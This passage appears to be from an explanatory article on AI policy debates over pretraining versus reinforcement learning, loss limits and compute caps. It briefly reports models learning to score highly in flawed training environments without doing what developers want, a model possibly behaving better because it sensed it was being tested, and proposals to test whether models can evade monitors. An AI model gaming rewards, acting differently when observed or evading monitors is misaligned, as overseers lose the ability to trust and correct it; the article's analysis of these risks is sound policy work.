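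Kaplan thinks that could be riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If the scoring is flawed, a model can learn to get a high score without doing what its developers want, and more training can strengthen that behavior. Some of the recently reported alignment incidents involved flawed environments.

He also found that models with stronger pretraining did better in automated tests for misaligned behavior. Among four models in the same round of later training, scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

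The comparison doesn't directly test the choice labs would face. It covers models with different pretraining, but provides little evidence about the effect of giving a weaker model more reinforcement learning. A better test would compare two equally capable models, one that gained its capabilities mostly through pretraining and the other mostly through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI worries more that stronger pretraining weakens oversight, because a model that can do more without a chain of thought leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts the evidence for this but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve too. He thinks it would be riskier to hold back pretraining while reinforcement learning advances quickly.

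#### Whether an imperfect limit would still help

Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit even though they think labs could get around it. They find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build smarter ones despite the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also expect labs to keep finding better pretraining methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes the same concern in Anthropic's reply. If someone steals the unused methods, or a company breaks the limit, capabilities could rise quickly towards where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods too. But they note that almost every way of slowing AI leaves something unused, and they think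 the extra time can be worth a faster catch-up later.

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named a specific measure, and Kaplan has since proposed a combination. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), labs would track a capability score after all training, test whether models can evade monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Because the capability score would reflect all training, including reinforcement learning, labs would have less reason to switch to reinforcement learning just to stay under a limit.

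Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and says it will use the time for alignment research and for protecting its models from theft. If it does, some protective work will come before a more capable model instead of after it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that labs wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, so that evaluators could examine the model before it helps build its successor.

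### Caps on training runs and limits on algorithm research

A government could instead limit the size of training runs, the search for better algorithms, or both. The choice depends on how much algorithms improve when training runs stop growing. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about four years a developer under the cap could match what 10^26 FLOP achieves today, so the proposal would also ban some algorithm research.

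But much of the measured progress in algorithms came from methods that help more in larger training runs. Forethought reports estimates from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, doubling in efficiency about every seven months. In runs held at 10^18 FLOP, they became only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months. If the slower rate applied under the cap, matching today's 10^26 FLOP runs would take about seven years instead of four. Researchers could take longer still, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and they may not find another improvement that large. A cap on training runs could therefore last longer, and governments would have less need to police research.

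In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes the opposite policy, letting training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that governments could hold algorithms back for long while training runs grow, because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice.

Based on his experience at Anthropic, Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. This may still be compatible with Forethought's argument, because a cap of 10^24 is a hundred times lower, and a lab could keep using more chips for experiments even if its largest run stopped growing. But it suggests that a cap near 10^26 would do little by itself. Forethought's estimates cover only pretraining, and nobody has measured how much the benefits of reinforcement learning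 depend on scale.

### Whether anyone can choose the order

Compute may determine the order of discoveries as well as their dates. According to Forethought, each increase in training compute makes new methods worth finding. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, seems to have needed the base models of about 2024, so finding the idea in 2019 would not have given people five more years with reasoning models. If the method in the opening example works only in systems close to the dangerous one, researchers can't study it in weaker systems, however early they think of it. They have more influence over when they find methods that already work at the current scale but that few people are looking for. These may include many tools for inspecting and monitoring models.

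Many methods improve both safety and capability. Training on human feedback made models better at following instructions and easier to sell. A chain of thought makes models more capable and gives monitors text to inspect. If Kaplan is right, even better pretraining can make a model easier to align. This overlap is less of a problem if compute fixes the date of powerful AI, because the capability gains then do little to bring that date forward. But they can still do harm before then, for instance by helping people misuse weaker systems.

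A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows which order is safer. Pachocki and Kaplan both want to slow down and have access to data that outsiders lack, yet they disagree about whether stronger pretraining or heavier reinforcement learning is more worrying. Deliberately changing the order based on either view could make things worse.

The safer order is easier to judge when one technology directly protects against another. Few people would want AI that finds security holes to arrive before AI that can repair them. But a single model can often do both, so safety depends on whether defenders get to use it before attackers do.
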